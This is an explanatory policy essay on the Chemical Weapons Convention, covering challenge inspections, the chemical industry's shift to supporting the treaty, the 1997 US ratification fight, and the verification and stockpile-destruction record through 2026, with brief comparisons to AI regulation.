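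The best-known breach involved the OPCW's inquiry into a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. In February 2020, the OPCW announced that two former officials had violated their duty to protect confidential information from the inquiry. In 2018, the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers and accused them of trying to hack the OPCW's network from a car parked nearby.

Both cases suggest that a secrecy system designed for factories also needs to withstand political disputes and hacking. The weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a file that someone could copy in full. A chemical process is harder to steal completely because it depends partly on equipment and experience.

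### The harder problem of military secrets

The Office of Technology Assessment judged that military secrets were a much greater problem in the talks than the trade secrets American negotiators often spoke of protecting. The main difficulty was challenge inspections, which a State Party can request at any site, declared or not, where it suspects a violation. That could include an air base or an intelligence facility with no chemical industry.

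Military secrecy also affected routine inspections. In June 1991, chemical industry associations proposed that any plant able to make warfare agents or their precursors be open to random inspection. The US government supported the idea at first, then worried about sensitive military sites that made or stored chemicals covered by the treaty. It pushed for a narrower definition of which plants to cover, as did some developing countries that wanted to protect their young chemical industries. The final system covered more plants than earlier drafts, but fewer than industry had proposed.

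Defence contractors had both trade secrets and military secrets. Some used listed chemicals to make advanced materials, including some for stealth aircraft. The Pentagon estimated that an inspection of a large, sensitive site could cost $200,000 to $500,000, mostly for staff time spent preparing. The Office of Technology Assessment thought these figures might be too high, partly because some expenses would occur only once.

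### How a challenge inspection works

The requesting government identifies the site and explains its concern to the Executive Council and the Director-General. The Convention sets a timetable for inspecting an undeclared site.

| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Executive Council may stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The Director-General notifies the host country |
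| Within 12 hours of landing | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 36 hours of landing | The team reaches the edge of the site |
| Up to 72 hours after that | The two sides may negotiate over the boundary and access |
| Within 108 hours of landing | The host must grant some access |
| Up to 84 hours | The team inspects, unless both sides agree to a longer visit |

The Council can stop a requested inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. This makes it very difficult for a suspected state to block an inspection with the help of a few allies. If the Council had to approve each request, its members could prevent an inspection by failing to agree.

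The request includes a proposed perimeter around the site. The host may propose a different one, normally a wider one that includes the whole area requested. If the two sides cannot agree in time, the host's perimeter becomes final, but the host must still provide access to the area inside the original one. Meanwhile, inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles leaving the site, though not private cars.

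With the minimum notice and the longest permitted delays, the host has 120 hours (12 + 108), or five days, before it must let inspectors in. That may be long enough to remove a few shells, but dismantling a production line and cleaning up every trace while inspectors watch the gates is much harder.

### Managed access

Once inspectors enter the site, the host can limit what they see under a procedure called managed access. If inspectors suspect that a hangar contains chemical bombs, the host might cover a secret aircraft inside, admit only one inspector and allow a test for listed chemicals. The host does not have to reveal the aircraft's design, but it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means.

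The host can also offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose a sample of rooms or documents. Suppose a base has 40 identical storerooms and inspectors may open four. If ten contain chemical weapons, the chance of finding at least one of these is:

1 − (30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37) ≈ 70%

If only one room contains weapons, the inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding them. This method works fairly well against a large stockpile, but poorly against a small one. The inspectors must also choose at the last moment, so that the host cannot move the weapons to another room.

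Managed access makes challenge inspections tolerable for governments with legitimate secrets, but a government that is violating the convention can use the same methods to delay and obstruct inspectors. Inspectors can report that the host's restrictions kept them from resolving the concern that led to the inspection. Other governments then have to decide how much suspicion those restrictions justify.

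### The limits set by the United States

The US Senate attached further protections when it approved the Convention in April 1997. One condition bars the government from sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. This prevents foreign laboratories from learning more about a company or military site than they were asked to find out. But it also makes an inconclusive on-site test harder to resolve, because other governments would have to rely on a laboratory in the suspected country.

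The Senate also required a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the owner of the site refused consent. To obtain one, the government must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and a foreign government's suspicion might not be enough. This condition has some basis in the Convention, which allows a host to take its constitutional obligations into account during a challenge inspection.

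The 1998 US implementing law went further and let the President refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. This is hard to reconcile with a system meant to allow inspections "anytime, anywhere", since a suspected country could decide that its secrets mattered more than the inspection. Other governments could also cite the American law to justify their own exceptions.

The same law lets firms seek compensation from the US government for losses caused by inspectors. This partly makes up for the OPCW's immunity without reducing inspectors' access.

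### Why nobody has requested one

According to a UKNA guide from 2023 or later, no State Party has ever initiated or received a challenge inspection. Before the treaty took effect, the Office of Technology Assessment expected requests to be rare because a request amounts to an accusation and has political consequences. This doesn't fully explain why there have been none, because the United States has publicly accused other States Parties of violations in its compliance reports and is evidently willing to accept at least some of those consequences.

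Governments with suspicions about undeclared sites have not used challenge inspections, which were designed for such cases. The more optimistic view that other checks work does not explain this. Routine inspections do give governments a less confrontational way to examine declared plants, and the possibility of a challenge may deter some cheating elsewhere.

The risk of finding nothing probably matters more. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence to identify the right building, and the accused government may then have five days to move the evidence. If inspectors find nothing, that government can claim they have cleared it. It could also retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites.

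Governments also have less risky options. They can raise a concern privately or ask for clarification through the Executive Council. After an attack on their own territory, they can also invite OPCW experts to help, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning. Each option either requires more cooperation from the suspected state than a challenge inspection does or avoids inspecting that state.

The long period without a request for a challenge inspection may itself discourage governments from making one, because the first request would look like an extraordinary escalation. But Britain and some other countries have held practice challenge inspections with the OPCW.

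## Why chemical firms came to support the treaty

Routine inspections depend on the cooperation of chemical companies, and for much of the twentieth century American companies would probably have refused to cooperate. In the 1920s some of them helped keep the United States out of the Geneva Protocol, which required far less of them. But by the late 1980s the industry's main trade association was working for a ban that would bring foreign inspectors into its members' plants.

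### From poison gas to Agent Orange

During the First World War, part of the American chemical industry made poison gas for the military. The industry later successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the Geneva Protocol, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The Protocol banned only the use of gas in war, so companies could still have made it, but an army that had promised not to use gas would presumably have bought less. As late as the 1960s, the industry was promoting higher spending on chemical warfare.

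The Vietnam War made military work much less attractive to chemical firms. US forces used napalm, an incendiary, and Agent Orange, a herbicide that contained a highly toxic dioxin. In 1966 and 1967 students held hundreds of demonstrations when recruiters from Dow Chemical, which made napalm, visited their campuses. Veterans later sued seven manufacturers of Agent Orange, and the companies settled for about $180 million, of which Monsanto paid about $83 million. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the public outcry had convinced manufacturers that military production could seriously damage their image.

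Chemical firms' image suffered in peacetime too. In the 1970s, residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, found chemicals from a company's old waste dump oozing up through their lawns. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), now the American Chemistry Council, began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical production capacity. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons for the decision. Member companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no weapons business to lose. They wanted to help write a treaty rather than have a bad one imposed on them. They also expected good publicity from supporting a ban and very bad publicity from opposing it.

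In October 1987 CMA's board formally committed the industry to working for the treaty. A treaty had looked much more likely since August, when the Soviet Union said it would accept intrusive inspections. CMA also set up a working group of senior executives from ten large companies, which met regularly with government officials. Its chairman was Will Carpenter of Monsanto, which had paid the largest share of the Agent Orange settlement.

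### The Army looks for a supplier

The US Army was still developing new chemical weapons in the 1980s. These were binary weapons, which hold two relatively non-toxic chemicals in separate canisters. The chemicals mix shortly before use or in flight to form a nerve agent such as sarin or VX. In 1982 the Army was looking for a company to make an ingredient for one of them.

Around 1990 the United States needed thionyl chloride, an industrial chemical with many civilian uses, to make binary chemical weapons. Occidental Chemical was among the firms that refused to sell it. The government tried to force a sale but gave up, and it did not try to buy the chemical abroad. In May 1990 the United States offered to stop making binary weapons. It is hard to say how much the firms' refusal contributed to that offer, because the United States was also negotiating a chemical weapons agreement with the Soviet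 Union at the time.

HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, a summary of research by the political scientist Karen Winzoski, says that public hostility to the weapons made firms nervous enough to turn down lucrative contracts. Their refusal is better evidence of a real change than a policy statement would be, because it lost them sales and annoyed their own government.

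### Canberra and the Geneva forum

In September 1989, about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries attended the Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons in Canberra, Australia. Diplomats from the Geneva talks met industry representatives who accounted for about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe jointly pledged "to work actively with governments to achieve a global ban on chemical weapons".

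The conference also led to an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva and gave the negotiators practical advice. Its members were CMA and the national associations of Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, along with a federation of European chemical associations. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the forum's work produced several provisions that limited how intrusive inspections could be and protected confidential information. Industry experts also helped shape the procedures for inspecting commercial plants.

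Carpenter later said that good communication had allowed industry "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what the treaty needed. This is a flattering account of his own side, but the diplomats did need advice from people who knew how chemical plants operate.

In a speech in January 1989, he said that companies whose products were only a step or two from weapons had already accepted that a good treaty meant "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". A hostile senator read this passage aloud eight years later, at a hearing transcribed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). By then CMA held that the final text protected firms well enough, but its board had committed to the treaty in 1987, when most of those protections were still being negotiated.

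### A request for more inspections

In June 1991 CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed that every plant in the world capable of making a warfare agent or a precursor should be open to random inspection. The negotiators had planned to inspect far fewer plants, and the talks had concentrated on those that made particular dual-use chemicals. The associations would accept the broader inspections only if the procedures let companies protect their legitimate business interests.

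The industry associations had a commercial reason to ask for broader inspections. The plants that made dual-use chemicals were mainly in Western countries, so a narrow system would have sent most inspectors to the associations' own members and none to many of their competitors. A broader system would spread the visits across more countries and make a visit to any one plant less likely.

Rough estimates from late 1992 show how large this effect could be. About 1,000 American plants were estimated to be above the reporting threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals, and at least 10,000 above the threshold for unlisted organic chemicals. The final treaty allows at most 20 visits a year to the two groups combined. At that rate, the average plant's annual chance of a visit would be 2 per cent in a pool of 1,000 and about 0.2 per cent in a pool of 11,000.

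The proposal also made sense for security, because under a narrow system, inspectors would never have made routine visits to adaptable plants that had not made a listed chemical.

The US government favoured the idea until it began to worry about exposing sensitive military sites, and then it pushed for a narrower definition. Some developing countries also pushed for a narrower definition, to protect their young chemical industries.

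Even so, the final category of "other chemical production facilities" covers many of the adaptable plants industry wanted to include. Companies were willing to accept more inspection of such plants than their governments were.

### Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty

The Convention restricts trade with countries that have not joined it. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the timing of these restrictions in years after the Convention entered into force, which it did on 29 April 1997.

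| Category | Exports to countries outside the Convention |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Banned from entry into force |
| Schedule 2 | Until 29 April 2000, only with a certificate that the chemical is for a permitted use; banned after that date |
| Schedule 3 | Only with such a certificate, with the possibility of stricter controls after 29 April 2002 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | No restriction |

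These limits keep listed chemicals away from governments that have not accepted inspections. They also put commercial pressure on governments to join, since a country that stays out loses suppliers and customers. The Schedule 2 ban covers both sales to outside countries and purchases from them.

The United States had insisted on these sanctions under Presidents Reagan and Bush, according to Senator Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee. By early 1997 it risked facing them itself, because enough other countries had ratified the Convention to bring it into force. If the United States had stayed out, American firms could still have sold thiodiglycol to Germany for three years, with the right paperwork, but after that a German ink maker would have had to buy it elsewhere.

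CMA's estimate of the losses changed several times. In the autumn of 1996 it said American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports. In March 1997, according to the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, it lowered the upper limit to $227 million. At a hearing on 15 April, CMA's president, Frederick Webber, said the correct figure was $500–600 million, but that this included imports as well as exports.

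Even the first estimate was small for an industry of this size. Webber told the committee that American chemical companies sold more than $365 billion worth of products a year and exported more than $60 billion. A loss of $600 million would have been about 1 per cent of those exports, and a loss of $227 million less than 0.4 per cent. He called the estimates the "tip of the iceberg" but did not say how much more the companies could lose.

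Helms raised a better objection about Amiton, a Schedule 2 pesticide. He said that it accounted for more than half of CMA's revised figure and that the United States sold it almost entirely to countries that had not ratified the treaty. Webber did not have the numbers and could not answer. If Helms was right, the estimate was misleading, because the United States could keep selling Amiton to those countries if it stayed out of the Convention, but would lose the sales after April 2000 if it joined and they did not.

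### Withdrawal in 1996

President Clinton's administration expected little trouble in the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. The public supported a ban, the military leadership and the intelligence agencies backed the Convention, and two Republican presidents had negotiated it. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) describes what went wrong. All three worked at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, and two had spent months working for ratification, so they were hardly neutral.

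In their account, the administration did little to promote the treaty until it was almost too late, while conservative opponents lobbied Republican senators and their staff. In July 1996 aides to Helms and to Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, called in industry representatives and lectured them for an hour on the harm the treaty would do to their businesses. By late August, Republican staff had begun refusing to meet industry lobbyists, which was extraordinary in an election season.

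More than 50 former Reagan and Bush administration officials signed a list of the treaty's opponents. On 11 September Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, advised his former Senate colleagues against "illusory" arms control. Helms and his allies claimed to have enough votes to defeat the treaty, and the White House withdrew it.

Krepon and colleagues saw the argument as mainly a struggle within the Republican Party over foreign policy after the Cold War. One wing wanted to rely on American military strength, and the other thought treaties could add to it. This helps explain why the chemical industry's assurances persuaded so few opponents, many of whom considered the effect on chemical companies a secondary issue.

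### The hearing of 15 April 1997

Helms held a hearing on the treaty's effects on business two weeks before it was due to take effect. Six of the eight witnesses criticised the treaty, and Webber was one of the two who did not.

Critics complained mainly that CMA did not speak for small companies. Helms said that the association represented 191 firms, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher, called the cost of compliance an unfunded federal mandate. He repeated an argument by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, that large companies can cope with regulation and may benefit when it keeps smaller competitors out.

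Kevin Kearns, whose United States Business and Industrial Council represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned companies, said an inspection could cost a firm between $10,000 and $500,000. He accepted that the government's form might take only two and a half hours to fill in, but he thought a firm might need hundreds of hours to find out what to write, because an error could bring a fine of up to $50,000.

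Biden replied that the critics were using old numbers. He said 11 American facilities would fall under the Schedule 1 rules, fewer than 35 under Schedule 2 and about 100 under Schedule 3. As many as 1,800 companies would have to report unlisted organic chemicals. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would run much of the system, brought the declaration form for these companies. It was three pages long, mostly addresses and boxes to tick.

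The critics' higher figures had some basis. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment had reported estimates of 200 to 300 American plants for Schedule 2 alone and at least 10,000 for unlisted organic chemicals. Later estimates were lower, probably in part because governments had since agreed, or were about to agree, to exempt plants that made only plastics, synthetic fibres or products of fermentation such as beer. Critics still listed breweries and plastics makers among the businesses likely to be harmed.

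Many small companies did not know whether the treaty applied to them. Wayne Spears, whose plastic pipe-fitting company employed 1,100 people, said he would not go ahead with an expansion that could create 200 to 300 jobs until he knew what the treaty would require. He was especially worried about surprise visits. "There is no way I want some guy coming into my plant," he told the committee. After Spears had left, Biden said the company would never be inspected. This was true of routine inspections, because the company produced none of the relevant chemicals. A challenge inspection could in principle take place anywhere, though a government would be very unlikely to request one at a maker of sprinkler fittings.

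Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, misunderstood the rules. It wrote in a letter that it expected to spend up to $500,000 a year reporting its use of chlorine, sulphur, hydrogen, hydrogen chloride, sulphuric acid, ammonia and sodium hydroxide. None of these substances is on the three lists, and none contains carbon, so they do not count as unlisted organic chemicals either. Biden missed the error and told the committee that the refiner would come under the inspection system if it produced enough of these substances.

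Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, made the strongest case for the small firms. He supported the treaty's aim and said filling in the declaration would not be unduly burdensome. But Dixie made speciality organic chemicals in small batches, using methods it had developed itself, and an inspector watching one of its reactors could learn the whole process. Johnson said large producers of bulk chemicals had less to fear, because anyone could license their processes or look them up. Their competitive advantage came from the size and location of their plants.

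His argument helps explain how CMA and Dixie, a small CMA member, could disagree honestly about the same inspection. Webber acknowledged Dixie's concerns.

Biden told Johnson that he was about as likely to be inspected as to win the lottery, and Johnson said he would buy a ticket. An inspection was much more likely than that, since 20 visits a year among roughly 2,000 sites would give an average plant a 1 per cent chance each year and about an 18 per cent chance over 20 years. Reinsch replied more usefully that his department would help the company get a facility agreement that protected its secrets.

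Reinsch and Webber also said that plants like Dixie's would have no inspections for the first three years. Helms objected that the paragraphs he cited from the Verification Annex did not mention such a delay. The delay was in the next paragraph, though Webber conceded that it did not apply to challenge inspections.

Other witnesses thought inspections would help spies under any rules. Bruce Merrifield, a chemist and former Commerce Department official, estimated that industrial espionage already cost American companies between $25 billion and $100 billion a year. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described trials in which analysts learned classified details about rocket propellant from soil and water samples taken outside the buildings. Reinsch answered that American escorts would manage the inspectors' access. That did not fully answer Bailey's point, since nobody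 in her example had needed to go inside. However, a spy might be able to collect such samples without joining an inspection team.

Forbes and several others also doubted that the treaty would achieve anything. Forbes said that anyone could make chemical weapons in a basement or a bathtub, that Iran and other hostile states would cheat, and that the treaty would give Americans "a false sense of security". Kerry admitted that no such treaty could be foolproof. He pointed out that the United States had already decided to give up its own chemical weapons, so it had to choose between having some means of tracing precursors in other countries and having none.

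Forbes also said that if the exports at risk meant sales to countries such as Iran and China, they were "blood money". Webber was furious. He told the committee that his industry had long supported the toughest export controls in the world, and that companies whose products could be turned into weapons had a special responsibility to prevent that misuse.

He brought Lott a letter from about 40 members of CMA's board, including executives of Dow, DuPont and Monsanto. They wrote that the treaty's benefits far outweighed its costs, and that it required other countries to do what the United States was already doing. They also wrote that Congress had voted in 1985 to end chemical weapons production, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the Army's search for ingredients around 1990.

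Sterling Chemicals appeared on both sides. Bailey read out a letter from its chief executive, who wanted a worldwide ban on chemical weapons but had serious misgivings about this treaty. He expected a single inspection to cost at least $200,000 to $300,000. The letter surprised Webber, because another senior Sterling executive had just signed the board's letter supporting the treaty.

### The vote

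The Senate approved the Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. All 45 Democrats voted for it, and Republicans voted 29 to 26 in favour. Every member of the Republican leadership except Lott voted against it. The United States joined in time to be an original member.

The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the treaty. One requires the government to urgently seek a challenge inspection when it has "persuasive information" about a violation, though the United States has never requested one.

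Accounts differ on how much the chemical industry contributed to this result. Winzoski's 2007 doctoral thesis, *The effects of American scientific communities and industry*, concluded that the industry contributed tremendously to the treaty's success. Krepon and colleagues give more weight to Clinton's late campaign and bargaining with Lott. Both could be right. CMA supported the treaty throughout 1996, when ratification failed, so its support was clearly not enough. But it is hard to see 29 Republicans voting in favour if the largest chemical companies had testified alongside Forbes and Kearns.

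### Outside the United States

European companies acted much like the American ones. Their associations joined the Canberra pledge and the Geneva forum. Executives from Akzo Nobel, Bayer, ICI, Shell and other European groups, or from their American subsidiaries, also signed CMA's letter in 1997.

Some chemical firms also had reputations to protect. In January 1989, eight months before the Canberra conference, newspapers reported that a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The scandal embarrassed the West German government and gave other chemical companies a reason to be seen opposing chemical weapons. Talks with industry were already under way, however, so it would be too strong to say that the scandal caused these companies to support the treaty.

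Japan's chemical industry association also joined the pledge and the forum. In early 1993 the country's trade ministry surveyed its factories and estimated that between 2,000 and 3,000, about half of all chemical factories in Japan, would have to file annual reports, but that only about 100 would be liable to inspection. Few companies therefore needed to worry about inspectors. The main trade rules also gave Japanese companies a reason to want their government to join, because if Japan had stayed outside the treaty, its exporters would have faced the same limits as American ones.

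Developing countries were more guarded, as some had shown by resisting the 1991 proposal. All six members of the industry forum represented industrial countries or regions, so a young company in India or Brazil had to rely mainly on its government to defend its interests. A company like DuPont or Bayer could also work through an association that advised the negotiators directly.

### Why the companies changed their minds

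The simplest explanation is that firms had little chemical weapons business left to lose. That may not fully explain their support, because firms refused a chance to earn money from binary weapons, and they sent experts to Geneva for years when staying neutral would have been much less work. Any comparison with AI still has to allow for how little business the chemical firms stood to lose, since a ban on some kinds of AI might affect products that companies sell.

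"Opting out of the Iron Triangle" (Winzoski, 2011) draws on trade and scientific magazines from 1959 to 2005. It argues that chemical companies left the "iron triangle", the alliance of military officials, legislators and contractors that is supposed to keep weapons spending high, mainly to repair their public image after Agent Orange and other scandals. On this account, companies may accept costly rules if a better image will protect their profits in the long run.

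The order of events fits her argument well. The industry changed its position after Vietnam and became more firmly committed in the years after Bhopal. Public opinion also gave it a reason to stay committed. In a February 1997 survey of 1,000 American adults, 84 per cent supported the Convention. Helms cited an April poll, taken after weeks of criticism on radio and television, in which only 31 per cent did, so the support may have been shallow or dependent on how pollsters worded the question.

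Fear of bad publicity can't fully explain the industry's support, because poison gas also horrified people in the 1920s, when the industry lobbied against the Geneva Protocol. The industry may still have hoped for military business then. If so, its reputation mattered more later, when it had less military revenue to lose. In her thesis, Winzoski argued that companies involved in defence can pursue "more enlightened ends" than their own financial interests. That is difficult to test, because a company would have signed the pledge at Canberra whether it was acting from conviction or repairing its image.

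The companies' wish for their competitors to face equal burdens explains the June 1991 proposal much better than reputation does. Few members of the public would have noticed whether inspectors could visit only plants making listed chemicals or thousands of others as well, but broad inspections would reach plants in countries that the narrow system mostly left alone. CMA's argument in 1997 that other countries would have to meet American standards reflects the same interest in equal burdens.

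Even if the treaty treated foreign competitors equally, it could still burden small domestic firms more than large ones. The 1991 proposal would have covered adaptable batch plants like Dixie's, which had more secrets to lose than a bulk producer and fewer staff to deal with inspectors. Rumsfeld's suspicion that large companies might benefit was therefore reasonable. But the trade association for makers of speciality organic chemicals also supported the treaty, as did associations for pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. It seems unlikely that all these associations would have backed a scheme to drive their smaller members out of business.

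Chemical firms wanted to influence rules that were coming anyway, which explains much of what they did after 1987. Executives could see that the talks were making progress, and they obtained real changes to the inspection procedures. This motive explains less well what the industry did in 1978, six years before the United States presented its draft treaty, when nobody could be confident that the talks would produce anything. By April 1997, the Convention was about to take effect whatever the Senate did.

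Export markets probably mattered least to the original decision. The Office of Technology Assessment thought in 1993 that the treaty might eventually lead Washington to relax controls on chemical exports to other members, and that this would give American companies a strong incentive to support it. But by then CMA had supported a ban for 15 years. In 1997 Reinsch assured senators that the government would keep its controls on countries such as Iran and Libya even if they joined, and CMA continued to support the treaty. The threat of lost sales does help explain why the association lobbied so hard in the final months before ratification, when American companies were close to losing part of their trade.

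## What the record since 1997 shows

Jesse Helms opened a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1997 by saying it would address the treaty's "destructive effects" on American business, according to the transcript. The chemical industry's main association told the same senators that its members could accept the rules. Nearly thirty years of declarations and inspections now let us check these predictions, but most of the figures come from governments and trade associations, which both have reasons to present the burden as light.

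### The cost to industry

Estimates from 1993 put roughly 11,000 American plants above the reporting thresholds, and Helms later spoke of 3,000 to 8,000 companies. The Commerce Department assumes only 725 respondents in its paperwork estimate (Federal Register, 2025). A firm with several plants may count as one respondent, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but even Helms's lower figure looks about four times too high.

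The department expects these respondents to spend 15,815 hours a year on the forms, or about 22 hours each. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* earlier estimated 14,813 hours for 779 respondents, or 19 hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 2025 figure comes to about $1.6 million a year nationwide. American chemical companies were selling more than $365 billion worth of products a year in 1997.

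One critic at the hearing had warned that a firm might need hundreds of hours just to find out what to write. If all 725 respondents needed 200 hours each, the total would be 145,000 hours, nine times the official estimate. Some firms may well need that long, since a few could need far more time than the average. The government is also estimating the burden of paperwork it requires, and it lists the cost to the public as zero, apparently leaving out the value of the hours. A survey of what firms spend, including the cost of hosting inspectors, would be better evidence.

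The forecasts for listed chemicals were also too high. The 1993 estimate for Schedule 2 was 200 to 300 American plants. A chart in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) shows no more than 80 declarable facilities for any of the three schedules in any year from 2000 to 2006. The bulletin also reported that Schedule 2 activity had declined since the American rules came out. Some firms may have given up a listed chemical to escape the rules, and a count of forms and hours would not include that cost.

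Inspections have been infrequent in Britain. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, the country's Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites received 149 inspections from 1997 to 2025, about five a year. In 2025 they received three, one of which included sampling.

Industry's own statements are consistent with this. Cal Dooley, head of the American Chemistry Council, addressed the OPCW's members in late 2016 on behalf of the International Council of Chemical Associations. In *ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, he said that support for the treaty was a condition of membership in the international council. He complained that the OPCW's work on chemical safety might imply that the industry was fundamentally unsafe, but he raised no objection to inspections. No theft of trade secrets by an inspector appears to have become public.

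Dooley spoke for associations, which the critics of 1997 had said did not represent small firms. A company like Dixie Chemical might give a different account. Still, the evidence suggests that the treaty did little harm to the industry as a whole, and that its opponents greatly overestimated the cost.

### No known violation at a declared plant

No routine industry inspection appears to have led to a public finding that a civilian plant was making chemical weapons or supplying someone who was. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that inspectors visited 200 sites in 39 countries in 2025: 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2, 10 Schedule 3 and 130 plants making unlisted organic chemicals. Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, mentioned no violation at any of them. All inspections in Britain that year ended without unresolved issues.

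Inspection reports are confidential, so the public might not hear about a doubtful case. A proven case would be much harder to keep secret, because governments would have to decide how to respond.

A clean record could mean that inspections deterred governments from misusing their factories, or that governments misused them and inspectors couldn't tell. How much the record proves depends on how many factories are misused and how good inspectors are at detecting it.

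Suppose that inspectors visit a random 4 per cent of declared plants each year, and that *k* plants make weapons throughout a decade. If inspectors recognise illicit production on a fraction *d* of their visits to such plants, the chance that they find nothing in ten years is:

(1 − 0.04*d*)^(10*k*)

| Plants making weapons | Inspectors recognise it on half of visits | Inspectors recognise it on one visit in 20 |
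|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 98% |
| 10 | 13% | 82% |
| 50 | Under 0.1% | 37% |

If inspectors are reasonably competent, a decade of inspections that finds no cheating is strong evidence against dozens of cheating plants and fair evidence against ten. It is very weak evidence against a single plant, which may be all that a small weapons programme needs. If inspectors nearly always miss cheating, even fifty cheating plants could plausibly go undetected.

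### Deterrence or blindness

Routine verification may have missed some violations. Tucker (2010) pointed out in *The Future of Chemical Weapons* that it relied on the schedules, which left out a number of newer agents. He also cited Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet Novichok programme. Mirzayanov said the programme's scientists designed ingredients for some of these agents that lacked the usual chemical signs of a nerve agent and that ordinary pesticide plants could make.

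A government could also develop a chemical agent and test a small production line in secret, then wait until a war began to convert its civilian factories to weapons production. Inspectors visiting those factories in peacetime would correctly report that they were making pesticides, but other governments would still have reason to worry. American intelligence officials suspected Iran of following this strategy.

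The evidence for deterrence is mostly indirect. Before joining the Convention in 2004, Libya had hidden a chemical weapons plant inside a pharmaceutical factory at Rabta, so at least one government found a civilian disguise useful when it faced no inspections. In 2005 the United States accused China, Iran and Russia of keeping undeclared development or production facilities. If the accusations were right, these countries had kept that work out of the plants that inspectors visit. But armies have often preferred their own secure sites anyway, so inspections may have had little to do with it.

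The OPCW could get better evidence by running exercises at cooperating plants, similar to the trial inspections before 1993 that tested how much a visitor could steal. The hosts would falsify some batch records or leave harmless traces that stand in for a warfare agent, without telling the inspectors. The results would show how much a host could hide and give an estimate of *d*, which is currently unknown.

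The files of a fallen government could show why its officials used or avoided civilian factories. They might show that officials rejected a factory because inspectors might come, which would be evidence that inspections deter, or that officials used a factory that passed inspection, which would be evidence that inspections miss weapons work. Syria's new authorities have handed over more than 100,000 pages on the old government's weapons programme, so the OPCW may already have some of this evidence.

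### The declared stockpiles

The Convention's clearest success is the destruction of the declared stockpiles. Tucker counted nearly twenty countries that possessed chemical weapons in the 1980s. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in 2023, and by then the OPCW had verified the destruction of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents.

Destruction took far longer than the treaty allowed. Albania finished in 2007, South Korea in 2008 and India in 2009, but the United States and Russia held most of the weapons. At the end of 2009, the United States had destroyed 66 per cent of its stockpile and Russia 45 per cent, and the final deadline was April 2012. *Agent of change?* (Vignard, Kelle and colleagues, 2012) reported that more than 50,000 tonnes had been destroyed, over 70 per cent of the world's stockpile. The United States finished eleven years late. The delay didn't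 lead either country to abandon the treaty, although that had been a real fear.

Some weapons fall outside this total. Japan left chemical munitions in China, and by the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far, according to the OPCW. North Korea never joined the Convention, and South Korea has estimated the North's stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes.

The industry rules contributed little to destroying the weapons, because destruction took place under a separate part of the treaty. They matter more for keeping the weapons from coming back. Inspectors also still visit some former weapons factories that now make civilian products, including one in Russia and one in Iraq in the months before March 2026.

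### Syria

On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces fired rockets carrying sarin into Ghouta, near Damascus. The attack killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Syria had not yet joined the Convention, so it did not have to file declarations or accept inspections. It joined weeks later under the threat of American airstrikes.

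President Bashar al-Assad's government then declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, and the OPCW supervised the destruction of the declared weapons, but the attacks continued. In January 2026 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of the Syrian air force's Tiger Forces had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. It was the seventh incident they had investigated.

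Syria's declaration was also seriously incomplete. According to the OPCW, more than 100 further locations may have been involved in the programme, and by March 2026 the Secretariat had resolved only seven of the 26 outstanding issues it had identified since 2014. After Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors found nerve agent indicators at one undeclared site and a warfare agent at another. In May 2026 they reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first in Syria since 2014.

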